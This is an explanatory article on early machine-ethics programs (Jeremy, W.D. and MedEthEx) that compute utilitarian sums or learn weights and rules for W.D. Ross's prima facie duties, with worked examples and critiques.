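# W.D.: a program that learns to weigh W.D. Ross's prima facie duties

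## Ross's duties and the problem of conflict between them

W.D. is a small computer program that learns how much weight to give different moral duties when they conflict. The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built it in the mid-2000s. They presented it alongside a second program, Jeremy, which adds up pleasures and displeasures as the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham proposed. W.D. is named after William David Ross (1877–1971), the Scottish philosopher whose theory of duty it applies.

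### Ross's theory

Ross published the theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930), arguing against two rival views. Immanuel Kant held that some moral rules have no exceptions, so that lying is wrong even when a would-be murderer asks where your friend is. The "ideal utilitarians", chiefly G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, held that an act is right if it produces at least as much good overall as any alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross thought both views oversimplify moral life. Most people think it permissible to lie to the murderer. A person deciding whether to keep a promise thinks mainly about having made it, and much less about the good that keeping it would do. Utilitarians also treat other people only as possible beneficiaries, when they may be creditors, parents or friends as well.

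Ross proposed several prima facie duties instead of one master principle. A prima facie duty is an obligation that holds unless a stronger obligation overrides it in a particular case. In one of his examples, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to help the victims of an accident. Helping is then what the person ought to do, all things considered, which Ross calls the duty proper, or actual duty. The promise still matters, so the person who breaks it feels some compunction and ought to make it up to the friend.

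Ross thought "prima facie duty" an unfortunate phrase. It refers to a consideration that counts for or against an act, which is not strictly a duty. The Latin, meaning "at first sight", also wrongly suggests something that might vanish on a closer look. If one person has wronged another, that is an objective fact about their situation, and it counts in favour of compensation whatever else is true. Ross also described a prima facie duty as a tendency. An act that keeps a promise tends to be right in that respect, but whether it is right on the whole depends on everything else about it.

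Ross's list has seven entries. The glosses below follow Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*:

- Fidelity: keep promises and voluntary agreements. A lodger who agreed to feed the landlord's cat should feed it.
- Reparation: make amends for wrongs already done. A driver who dents a parked car should pay for the repair.
- Gratitude: return favours. Someone whose neighbour minded the children during an illness should help when the neighbour falls ill.
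- Justice: treat people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and any rights they have. An editor should credit the reporter who did the work.
- Beneficence: bring about as much good as possible. A doctor on holiday has reason to treat a stranger who collapses.
- Nonmaleficence: cause as little harm as possible. A pharmacist should not sell a medicine that may be contaminated.
- Self-improvement: develop one's own talents. A gifted pianist has reason to practise.

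Anderson and colleagues call the first four duties Kantian in spirit. They trace beneficence and nonmaleficence to utilitarianism, and self-improvement to ethical egoism, the theory that each person ought to pursue their own good. Because Ross separates nonmaleficence from beneficence and gives it more weight, he can explain why it seems wrong to kill one person to save five. A utilitarian would weigh the harm to one person against the benefit to the others in a single sum.

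Ross did not regard the list as final, and not all readers count seven duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five basic duties, leaving out justice and self-improvement, which Ross was inclined to bring under the general duty to produce good. Many familiar obligations derive from the basic duties. For example, lying is wrong partly because it injures the hearer and partly because people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to say what they think.

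### What Ross says about conflict

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* notes that Ross suggests every moral decision involves at least some conflict between duties. Most of these conflicts are easy to settle, as when a lie would save innocent lives. For the rest, Ross says the right act is the one, of all those open to a person, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. But he gives no scale for measuring that balance, and he denies that any general rule determines how stringent the duties are relative to one another.

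Ross holds that some duties usually outweigh others. The duty not to harm anyone is more pressing than the duty to do good to everyone, unless the good very substantially outweighs the harm. Fidelity, reparation and gratitude also generally outweigh beneficence, because they rest on a particular relation between two people. People ought to pay their debts before giving to charity, even if the charity would do more good with the money.

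Ross imagines a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 units for a second person, who has been promised nothing. A utilitarian who counts only the units must prefer the second act. Ross thinks this is plainly mistaken and says that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking the promise, though he does not say how much greater.

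When these rough comparisons don't settle a case, Ross quotes Aristotle: "the decision rests with perception." The person considers everything for and against each act in the particular case, then judges. The principles inform the judgment, but nobody deduces the verdict from them. Ross is not a relativist, since two people may disagree about a case and one of them can be wrong, just as jurors may disagree about a defendant who is in fact guilty. But he admitted that anyone who acts when duties conflict takes a moral risk.

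### The missing decision procedure

The Andersons and Armen accepted most of this. In her 2005 paper *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Susan Leigh Anderson sides with Ross against every theory built on a single absolute duty, because it is easy to devise a counterexample to any of them. She also sees an advantage in his list being open, since theorists can amend or add a duty to explain what ethical experts think about a particular case. She thinks the main problem is that the theory has no decision procedure for cases where the duties conflict, which are common.

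Anderson and colleagues worry that if intuition alone resolves a conflict, people can rationalise doing whatever they feel like by declaring whichever duty supports it the most important one in this case. A borrower who would rather not repay a friend, for example, can always claim a more pressing duty of beneficence towards somebody else.

They measured Ross's theory against four requirements that go back to a 1999 essay by Susan Leigh Anderson. The requirements apply to action-based ethical theories, which are about which actions are right rather than what sort of person to be. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, an article for general readers in Philosophy Now, the Andersons explain that they chose this kind of theory because they are concerned with what machines do, not what machines are.

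Consistency requires that a theory never classify the same action, in the same circumstances, as both right and wrong. Ross's theory appears to do so whenever one duty favours an act and another forbids it. Completeness requires an answer to any dilemma a person might face, and practicality requires that people be able to follow the theory. A theory that only lists the considerations on each side gives no single answer, so people cannot follow it because they do not know what they ought to do. The theory must also agree with the intuition of expert ethicists. Rationalisation is again a danger here, since people left to their own judgment may talk themselves into an act that ethicists, and most other people, would consider wrong.

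The charge of inconsistency is the least convincing. A prima facie duty is a consideration, not a verdict, so a promise that favours an act does not contradict a harm that counts against it, just as a house's low price does not contradict its leaking roof when someone is deciding whether to buy it. Ross's theory would contradict itself only if it implied two verdicts about a person's actual duty, and Ross holds that there is just one. The complaints about completeness and practicality are harder to answer, although Ross would have disputed the expectation behind them. He thought an ethical theory should not discard well-considered convictions just to be systematic, and he would have suspected a general formula of doing that. But a program has no trained moral perception to rely on, so somebody must give it a rule or a method for finding one.

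Susan Leigh Anderson herself relaxes one of the four demands, completeness. She argues that a machine's ethical theory cannot be more complete than the one experts accept, and experts still disagree about some dilemmas. She therefore treats completeness as an ideal and advises anyone working on such machines to allow for grey areas and later revision. She does not conclude that both sides of a moral disagreement are correct. Most ethicists, she writes, believe that every dilemma has a right answer in principle, even if nobody yet knows it. She does not relax the demand for consistency, which she considers essential to rationality. She expects machines to be much more consistent than people, who abandon their principles when they get carried away by emotion.

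### Reflective equilibrium

The three turned to the political philosopher John Rawls for a way to find the missing rule. Rawls outlined a decision procedure for ethics in 1951, and later called the goal of such reasoning reflective equilibrium. A person starts with seemingly secure judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that would account for them, and then tests the principles on new cases. When a principle gives an answer that seems wrong, the person revises either the principle or the judgment, and continues until they fit.

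Anderson and colleagues turned this into a working procedure. They find or invent dilemmas in which prima facie duties conflict but ethicists agree on the right action. A machine-learning program generalises from those cases to a decision principle, a rule for determining which of two actions is ethically preferable. The researchers then test the principle on further cases and refine it where its results differ from ethicists' judgments.

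The method appeals to programmers because learning from labelled examples works the same way. A program infers a general rule from examples with known answers, then corrects the rule when it gets a new example wrong. The method also fits Ross's view of ethics. He described the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as "the data of ethics" and compared them to sense-perceptions in natural science. If judgments about cases are data, a program may be able to find a pattern in them that Ross never wrote down.

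But it is only part of Rawls's method. In full reflective equilibrium, a well-supported principle can persuade someone to give up a judgment about a case. In the routine that Anderson and colleagues describe, the program revises only the principle, to fit the ethicists' answers. The researchers acknowledge that the program can learn a principle only to the extent that experts agree on the answers. It can extend a consensus to new cases, but it can't learn from cases on which the experts disagree.

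### Machine ethics and explicit ethical agents

The Andersons were among the founders of machine ethics, the attempt to make machines behave acceptably towards people and perhaps other machines. The older field of computer ethics mostly concerns what people do with computers. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalls that most people at the turn of the century considered the idea of machine ethics science fiction. The project's original purpose was to give evidence that even limited autonomous systems can act in ethically significant ways, that a computer can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does.

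The Andersons adopted the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that pays out the correct sum, behaves well because its designers built the right limits into it, and it contains no representation of an ethical principle. An explicit ethical agent does contain such principles and uses them to work out the best action in a dilemma. Moor also described full ethical agents, such as adult humans. The Andersons aimed only to build explicit agents, and held that a machine can determine the right action and justify it without the consciousness or free will that moral responsibility might require.

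They wanted principles that a machine can cite for two main reasons. First, people can inspect and dispute a stated principle, but users cannot check the reasoning of a machine that gives correct answers without explaining them. Second, a principle can apply to situations that no designer foresaw. Anderson treats a judgment about a dilemma new to the machine as a sign that the machine itself, and not only its designer, is reasoning about ethics.

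Their first programs nonetheless only advised people. The user of such a program can supply facts that a computer would struggle to gather, and can decide disputed cases. Anderson also gives a philosophical reason for starting with advisors. If a machine is to follow moral principles in its own conduct, its makers must decide whether it has moral standing, because that determines whether its own interests count. They don't have to decide this for a program that only advises on dealings between human beings.

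### The order of the publications

The Andersons and Armen set out the case for machine ethics and described their first prototypes at a 2004 workshop of the artificial intelligence association AAAI. The project's website, Machine Ethics, lists Jeremy under that date. Anderson and Anderson (2011) explain in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* that they began with Bentham's theory because it was ideally suited to computation. The paper on implementing two action-based theories, Bentham's and Ross's, followed at AAAI's 2005 Fall Symposium on machine ethics. The symposium's programme also included work on utilitarian robots and the logic of obligation (AAAI 2005). MedEthEx, an advisor on medical ethics, appeared at another 2005 symposium and more fully in 2006. GenEth, which extends the method to any domain, appeared in a conference paper in 2014 and a journal article in 2018.

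## Jeremy and W.D.: adding up pleasures and weighing duties

Jeremy applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure minus displeasure for everyone affected. Bentham had already described ethics as "moral arithmetic", so the Andersons and Armen only had to program the calculation. W.D. also calculates a total, but it adds up how well an action meets several duties, some of which count more than others.

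### How Jeremy works

The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person whom it affects, then chooses two rough estimates. One is how pleasant or unpleasant the action would be for that person, and the other is how likely that effect is. Anderson and colleagues give the numbers that Jeremy assigns to the answers:

- Pleasure: very pleasurable 2, somewhat pleasurable 1, neither 0, somewhat displeasurable -1, very displeasurable -2.
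- Likelihood: very likely 0.8, somewhat likely 0.5, not very likely 0.2.

The user repeats this for every person and every action under consideration. Jeremy multiplies each pleasure by its likelihood and adds up the results:

net pleasure of an action = sum of (pleasure × likelihood) for everyone affected

It then displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays them all, because they are equally right under the theory.

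Suppose Maya has one free evening. She can visit her grandfather in hospital or go to a concert with a friend. With invented estimates, the calculation might look like this:

| Person affected | Visit the grandfather | Go to the concert |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | -1 × 0.8 = -0.8 |
| Maya | -1 × 0.5 = -0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Friend | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Net pleasure | 1.1 | 1.0 |

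Jeremy would recommend the visit. But if Maya thinks there is a small chance that her friend will be disappointed, she should enter -1 × 0.2 instead of 0. The visit then scores 0.9, and Jeremy recommends the concert. The estimates are rough, and a small change in one of them can reverse the recommendation.

In 2007 the Andersons published a fuller formula, which multiplies intensity by duration as well as by probability. If duration is measured in days, a mild pleasure that lasts ten days and has a probability of 0.8 counts for 8, while an equally likely intense pleasure that lasts one day counts for 1.6. The simpler version ignores duration, so it treats the intense pleasure as twice as valuable.

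### What Jeremy showed about utilitarianism

Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine can follow the theory as well as a person with the same information, and perhaps better. People tend to estimate when they should calculate. They also favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some possible actions. A program can calculate strictly, count everyone equally and, in an ideal version, consider every possible action. The Andersons later added that a program's speed would help with decisions that affect very many people, such as those of a president or the head of a large company.

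These advantages belong mostly to the ideal version. Jeremy compares only the actions the user enters, and it relies on the user's estimates. If Maya exaggerates how much she would enjoy the concert, its total will be too high even though Jeremy's arithmetic is correct.

The researchers' main objection to the theory behind Jeremy was that it permits violations of individual rights, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They considered the theory consistent, complete and practical, but these violations meant it failed their requirement of agreement with ethicists' intuitions. In Jeremy's terms, the victim's death might count as -2 × 0.8, or -1.6, and the five rescues as 5 × 2 × 0.8, or 8, so killing the victim scores 6.4. John Stuart Mill had tried to show that utilitarianism can account for justice, but Anderson and colleagues report that ethicists generally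 remain unconvinced.

Jeremy's short scale makes the problem worse. Nothing can score below -2, so a death counts no more than any other "very displeasurable" experience. Three people who would very likely be somewhat pleased by a killing contribute 2.4, enough to outweigh the victim's -1.6. A utilitarian would blame the scale for this result, since a death usually takes away far more happiness than other very unpleasant experiences do. But widening the scale would not remove the original objection, because five lives would still outweigh one.

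The theory also leaves out desert, because what people deserve depends on what they have done and utilitarianism counts only future effects. If a manager has one bonus to award, Jeremy will select the employee who would enjoy it most, even if a colleague did all the work. The user could enter the effects of the unfairness on morale, but not the fact that the colleague earned the money.

### How W.D. weighs duties

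W.D. replaces the single measure of pleasure with Ross's duties. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 machines with some ethical theory built in, date both programs to 2004. They explain that W.D.'s user decides how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty. The program then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum:

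score of an action = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + ... + (w₇ × v₇)

Each v is a duty value, which measures how far the action satisfies or violates one duty, and each w is a weight, which measures how much that duty counts. On the scale Anderson and colleagues used in 2006, duty values run from -2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, with 0 for a duty that is not involved.

The later work on duties kept one idea from utilitarianism. A duty value takes account of how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people are affected. Jeremy's user enters the effects on each person separately, but someone choosing a duty value has to combine these factors into one number.

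When there are only two actions, the program can work with duty differences. It subtracts the second action's duty values from the first's, multiplies each difference by the weight of its duty and adds up the results. The program favours the first action if the total is positive and the second if it is negative. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them doubles the total without changing its sign.

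A weighted sum is an obvious way to turn Ross's theory into a procedure. *A Case of Value Pluralism*, a set of teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, suggests a similar method. It scores each action from 0 to 10 on each duty, weights nonmaleficence at 100% and reparation at 90%, and adds up the weighted scores. But the person making the decision also chooses the weights, and so can favour whichever action they prefer. Training a program on agreed cases is meant to take the choice of weights away from the user.

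### The gutters and the stranded friend

In Philosophy Now, the Andersons give an example in which three duties conflict. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean their overflowing gutters today. Just before you leave, a friend whose car has broken down phones to ask for a lift and mentions that you owe her a favour. Fidelity supports keeping the promise, gratitude supports helping the friend, and beneficence gives you some reason to do either.

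The Andersons do not put numbers on this case, but a user of W.D. might enter the following:

| Duty | Clean the gutters | Help the friend | Duty difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | +2 | -2 | +4 |
| Gratitude | -1 | +1 | -2 |
| Beneficence | +1 | +2 | -1 |

If every duty has a weight of 1, the total is 4 - 2 - 1 = +1, and W.D. chooses the gutters. The result depends heavily on how serious the user thinks breaking the promise would be. If the gutters can safely wait and the user enters -1 instead of -2 for fidelity, the difference for that duty falls from +4 to +3, the total becomes 0, and the two actions tie.

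Now suppose a trainer, an ethicist who supplies the correct answers, says that you should help the friend. The weights have to change. With weights of 0.6 for fidelity, 1.2 for gratitude and 1.1 for beneficence, the total becomes 2.4 - 2.4 - 1.1 = -1.1, and W.D. chooses the friend.

### Learning the weights

Tolmeijer and colleagues class W.D. as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up methods, which suits a program that takes its duties from Ross and its weights from cases. They list its technical approach under optimisation, not learning, and give no rule for changing the weights.

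W.D. may have used a different rule, but the perceptron rule, a simple method from the 1950s for training a weighted sum, shows how such learning can work. Under this rule, the program leaves the weights unchanged when it agrees with the trainer. When it disagrees, it takes the difference in favour of the trainer's answer for each duty, multiplies it by a small number such as 0.1, and adds the result to that duty's weight. In the gutters case, the differences in favour of the friend are -4, +2 and +1, so the weights move from 1, 1 and 1 to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.1, which are the weights that reversed the choice.

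But beneficence now counts for almost twice as much as fidelity, although Ross thought that fidelity usually matters more. A second training case can correct this. A borrower has promised to repay a loan today, but could do more good by giving the money to charity. Say that the differences in favour of repayment are +2 for fidelity and -2 for beneficence, and that the trainer, like Ross, says to repay. The program goes back and forth between the two cases:

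| Correction | Fidelity | Gratitude | Beneficence | Gutters total | Loan total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 1 (gutters) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | -1.1 | -1.0 |
| 2 (loan) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | -0.1 | -0.2 |
| 3 (loan) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| 4 (gutters) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | -1.2 | -0.4 |
| 5 (loan) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | -0.2 | +0.4 |

To match the trainer's answers, the total must be negative for the gutters and positive for the loan. The program gets both right only after the fifth correction, because fixing one case twice undoes the other.

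These two answers also commit the program to a ranking the trainer never stated. Write f, g and b for the weights of fidelity, gratitude and beneficence. The loan answer requires f to be greater than b, and the gutters answer requires 2g + b to be greater than 4f. Together they imply that g is more than one and a half times f. Whenever a favour and a promise are equally at stake and no other duty is involved, the program will return the favour and break the promise. Ross gives no such ranking, and the trainer might well reject it. A further case could expose the problem, but the trainer would have to think to test it.

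Tolmeijer and colleagues found no evaluation of W.D. or Jeremy, so how well W.D. handled new cases is unknown. This was common in the field, since more than half of the authors they surveyed gave no evaluation or only an informal one. By 2006 Anderson and colleagues had decided that linear weights could not capture the relationships between duties, and had begun learning logical rules instead.

### Fixed weights and Ross's judgment of cases

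Someone who accepts Ross's theory might object that W.D. leaves out the theory's most important step. Ross writes in *What Makes Right Actions Right* that a prima facie duty is "more or less incumbent on me according to the circumstances of the case", but W.D. gives each duty a single weight and uses it in every case.

The best reply is that W.D. can treat cases differently without changing its weights, because the duty values vary from case to case. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) discusses a promise to meet a friend that conflicts with helping your mother. If she needs to go to hospital, the urgency makes the answer fairly obvious. If she wants you to help her help other people, the answer is less clear. The final weights in the table above are 0.8 for fidelity and 0.6 for beneficence. Suppose keeping the promise has an advantage of 2 on fidelity,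 which contributes 1.6. If the hospital trip has an advantage of 4 on beneficence, it contributes 2.4 and wins. If helping her help others has an advantage of only 2, it contributes 1.2 and loses. The weights therefore don't rank the duties, since a duty with a lower weight can still prevail when enough is at stake.

This reply works only if the scale is long enough. Suppose one action fully keeps a serious promise and the other seriously breaks it. Fidelity then contributes 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, while beneficence can contribute at most 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If no other duty is involved, the program will keep the promise however many people need help. Ross thought that a sufficiently great good would justify breaking it. A longer scale would remove this limit, but the program would still trade promises against benefits at the same rate in every case. Ross never claimed that such a rate exists.

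The reply also leaves a lot to the user, who has to judge how serious each violation is if all the circumstances enter through the duty values. A user who wants to help the friend can enter a mild violation for the broken promise. The Andersons hoped to prevent this kind of rationalisation. W.D. does make it harder, because the user cannot change the weights to suit the occasion and has to write down a number that other people can dispute, but the user still needs much of the judgment that Ross described.

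The Andersons would not regard every departure from Ross as a fault. They point out in Philosophy Now that people may have no intuition about which duty should prevail, or their intuitions may differ. They wanted a method that would reduce the moral risk Ross accepted.

### Lucas and Comstock's defence of utilitarianism

Lucas and Comstock (2015) make a different criticism in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*. They think the Andersons gave up on utilitarianism too soon. They discuss EthEl, a later program by the Andersons that decides when to remind an elderly patient to take medication, but their main argument also applies to W.D. because it concerns the reasons for choosing Ross's theory.

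The Andersons had argued that Ross's theory is better than its rivals partly because it allows for "needed exceptions" to absolute principles. Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question. People do make exceptions in everyday life, but utilitarians and their opponents disagree about whether those exceptions are justified. A utilitarian might say that it is right to kill one person to save five and that the common intuition is mistaken. Requiring a theory to agree with intuition rules out this answer before anyone has argued against it.

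Lucas and Comstock propose satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism as an alternative. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough, though not necessarily the best. Their calculation includes the burden of gathering information. They combine this view with the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thinking. People should work out the consequences when they have enough time and information, but follow rules of thumb in ordinary life. These rules resemble Ross's duties but are justified only by their usefulness.

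Lucas and Comstock imagine a medical program, HedonMed, that works this way. It would start from the same expert judgments as EthEl and fall back on rules of thumb when it lacked time or data. As it learned more about what makes people happy, it might depart from those rules, perhaps so often that they no longer counted even as prima facie duties. HedonMed would also override a fully autonomous patient on rare occasions, when the patient's welfare required it, which EthEl, as Lucas and Comstock understand it, would never do.

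Lucas and Comstock also answer an objection that applies equally to W.D., that moral values cannot be reduced to numbers. For example, if John is fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 in compensation, John has misunderstood friendship. Lucas and Comstock agree that the difficulty is real, but say that every attempt to program ethics faces it. They compare assigning numbers to moral values with rating pain from 1 to 10 for a doctor, which seems odd at first but which most people can manage after some thought.

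The question-begging charge is fair against one argument for Ross, since a utilitarian has no reason to be impressed that Ross's theory permits exceptions the utilitarian considers wrong. The charge is weaker against learning from ethicists' judgments, because Lucas and Comstock accept that HedonMed must also begin with expert intuitions, and ask where else anyone could begin. They say HedonMed would withhold a decision so inhumane that everyone involved would want to switch the program off. The main disagreement is about how far later calculation may overturn the judgments a program starts with.

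Lucas and Comstock's account of satisficing also has trouble with the dilemmas W.D. was meant to settle. They call a decision minimally adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Yet they say a doctor should leave Paul in tolerable pain if Peter, who is nearby, needs the medicine to survive. Paul loses something, so the decision does not meet that condition, and they need some other way to compare his loss with Peter's gain. The gutters case raises the same problem, since either the parents or the friend will be let down. Lucas and Comstock report that their theory and the Andersons' lead to the same decision in the eldercare case, so that case cannot show which theory is better.

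## MedEthEx: learning rules in place of weights

MedEthEx advises health workers on one kind of ethical dilemma. It learns if-then rules instead of W.D.'s weighted sum, using inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Anderson and colleagues wanted the flexibility of rules because they did not know, for example, whether duties form a ranking or whether some groups of duties behave differently from others.

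### From seven duties to four principles

The program takes its duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Three of their four principles are also on Ross's list: beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The fourth, respect for autonomy, reflects medicine's move away from paternalism and requires health workers not to interfere with a patient's own decisions about treatment. According to *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), autonomy now often takes precedence when the four principles conflict. But Beauchamp and Childress, like Ross, give no procedure for settling conflicts.

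Anderson and colleagues had several reasons for the change. Four duties are easier to handle than seven, and one member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics. Health workers usually have enough information to judge how seriously an action affects each duty. New research and an ageing population had also made ethical advice in medicine more urgent. The most important reason was that ethicists agree more often about medicine than about other fields. The Andersons suggest this is because medicine has an ethically defensible goal, the patient's health, whereas in business or law ethics mostly limits how people pursue other goals.

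They then narrowed the task to a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

The answer depends partly on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. For that, the patient must sufficiently understand their condition and what will happen without treatment. The decision must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or an irrational fear.

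Justice plays no part in this dilemma, so each action has three duty values. For nonmaleficence, -2 means the action will probably allow severe harm that the treatment could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. The values for beneficence measure gains and losses in quality of life in the same way. Autonomy has only three possible values: -1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. The value -2 never applies because nobody forces treatment on the patient.

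### The trainer and the advisor

An ethicist teaches MedEthEx through a program called the trainer. For each case, the ethicist describes the possible actions, estimates how far each one satisfies or violates each duty, and states which action is right. The trainer stores the case and revises the decision principle to fit it.

Health workers use a separate advisor program that doesn't require them to choose duty values themselves. They answer questions about the case, and each answer leads either to another question or to a duty value. For autonomy, one question might be whether the patient understands the likely result of going without treatment. The program then applies the decision principle and displays the preferable action, if there is one.

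Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases:

- Antibiotic: a patient will probably die of an infection without an antibiotic, but refuses it because of long-standing religious beliefs. The decision is fully autonomous, so the health worker should accept it.
- Virus: a patient refuses medication that would only relieve some symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The decision is not fully autonomous, but too little is at stake to justify trying again.
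- Chemotherapy: a patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again.
- Surgery: a patient has a large benign growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses a simple and safe operation, and the doctor believes that depression explains the refusal. The doctor should try again because the operation could transform his life.

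The table lists the duty values in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column gives the duty differences in favour of the right action.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Duty differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | +2, +2, -1 | -2, -2, +2 | Accept | -4, -4, +3 |
| Virus | 0, +1, -1 | 0, -1, +1 | Accept | 0, -2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy | +1, +1, -1 | -1, -1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, -2 |
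| Surgery | 0, +2, -1 | 0, -2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, -2 |

### How the program learns its rules

MedEthEx learns a rule for when one action "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. The rule consists of clauses, each of which sets three minimums, one per duty difference. An action supersedes its alternative if its differences meet every minimum in at least one clause. Differences run from -4 to +4, so a minimum of -4 has no effect.

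Each training case supplies a positive example, in which the right action supersedes the wrong one, and a negative example with all the signs reversed. Anyone can follow the learning by hand, starting with no restrictions and raising each minimum only as far as necessary:

1. With no restrictions, every action supersedes every other. In the antibiotic case, the rule must exclude the wrong answer (4, 4, -3) without excluding the right one (-4, -4, 3). Only autonomy can do this, because the wrong answer scores higher on the other two duties. The rule becomes "autonomy at least -2".
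2. In the virus case, the right answer (0, -2, 2) meets this minimum, but so does the wrong one (0, 2, -2). The minimum for autonomy rises to -1.
3. In the chemotherapy case, the right answer (2, 2, -2) now fails and the wrong one (-2, -2, 2) passes. The antibiotic and virus cases can no longer share a clause, since any minimums low enough for both would let the wrong answer through. The antibiotic clause becomes "autonomy at least 3". The virus clause gains the condition "nonmaleficence at least -1". The chemotherapy case needs a clause of its own, "nonmaleficence at least 1 and autonomy at least -2".
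4. In the surgery case, the right answer (0, 4, -2) fits none of these clauses, so it gets another: "beneficence at least 3 and autonomy at least -2". The wrong answer (0, -4, 2) still passes the virus clause, which therefore also requires beneficence of at least -3.

The result is the same set of clauses that Anderson and colleagues published:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
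|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any | any | at least 3 |
| Virus | at least -1 | at least -3 | at least -1 |
| Chemotherapy | at least 1 | any | at least -2 |
| Surgery | any | at least 3 | at least -2 |

In words, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. Otherwise, the worker should accept it.

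### Could weights have done the same?

Anderson and colleagues do not work out an example to show that linear weights are too weak, but their training cases are enough to test the claim. Write n, b and a for the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. A weighted sum gives the right answers only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Antibiotic: 3a is greater than 4n + 4b, so a is greater than 4/3 of (n + b).
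- Virus: 2a is greater than 2b, so a is greater than b.
- Chemotherapy: 2n + 2b is greater than 2a, so a is less than n + b.
- Surgery: 4b is greater than 2a, so a is less than 2b.

The antibiotic and chemotherapy conditions can both hold only if n + b is negative, which makes a negative too. But the virus and surgery conditions require a to be between b and 2b, which is possible only if a is positive. So no set of weights can satisfy all four conditions.

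The difficulty arises because the medical stakes in the chemotherapy case are half those in the antibiotic case, while the value of autonomy falls only from 3 to 2. A weighted sum that favours the patient's choice when the stakes are highest must favour it even more clearly when they are halved. The ethicists reach the opposite conclusion because they treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive.

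But this failure also depends on the scale. Suppose accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +5 instead of +2. The autonomy difference in the antibiotic case would be 6, and weights of 1 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy would give the right answer in all four cases, each time with a total of +1. But if a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and risks some harm but no loss of quality of life, the total for trying again is 2 - 3 = -1, so the weighted sum favors accepting the refusal, whereas MedEthEx recommends trying again. No weights can match all of MedEthEx's answers at +5, but at +6, weights of 1.9, 1 and 1.8 do.

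The claim is therefore true of the scale the researchers used, but it doesn't show that weights in general are too weak for this dilemma. The advantage of rules is that they depend only on the order of the values, so nobody has to decide whether full autonomy deserves a 2 or a 6.

### What the result shows

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. After training on four, MedEthEx gave the answers the researchers considered correct in the other 14. The antibiotic clause covers eight of these, the virus clause one and the chemotherapy clause five.

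Twelve of the 14 cases were easy to settle by common sense. For example, if a health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably be fatal, they should also accept one that risks less. The other two cases involve refusals that are not fully autonomous and would lead to some or severe harm, but no loss of quality of life. MedEthEx had to extrapolate to these from the chemotherapy case, where the patient faced both harm and a loss of quality of life.

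These two cases matter for the researchers' main philosophical conclusion. The researchers say the learned principle supports Ross's view that nonmaleficence counts for more than beneficence, because any harm justifies trying again, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is severe. The training cases alone do not establish this ranking, since equal weights for the two duties fit all four cases on the longer scale. The program arrived at Ross's ranking because it adds only the conditions that the examples require to a clause, and the researchers then accepted its answers.

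The rules are also unreliable outside this dilemma. Consider an action that is better than its alternative by 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy. The alternative's differences are then -1, -3 and -1. Both actions meet the minimums in the virus clause, so each supersedes the other, even though the first is better on every duty. None of the 18 cases produces this contradiction. Anderson and colleagues describe the virus clause's coverage as somewhat speculative and expect to correct a clause when a new case shows it to be wrong. They chose logical rules partly because a computer can check them for consistency, and such a check would find this fault.

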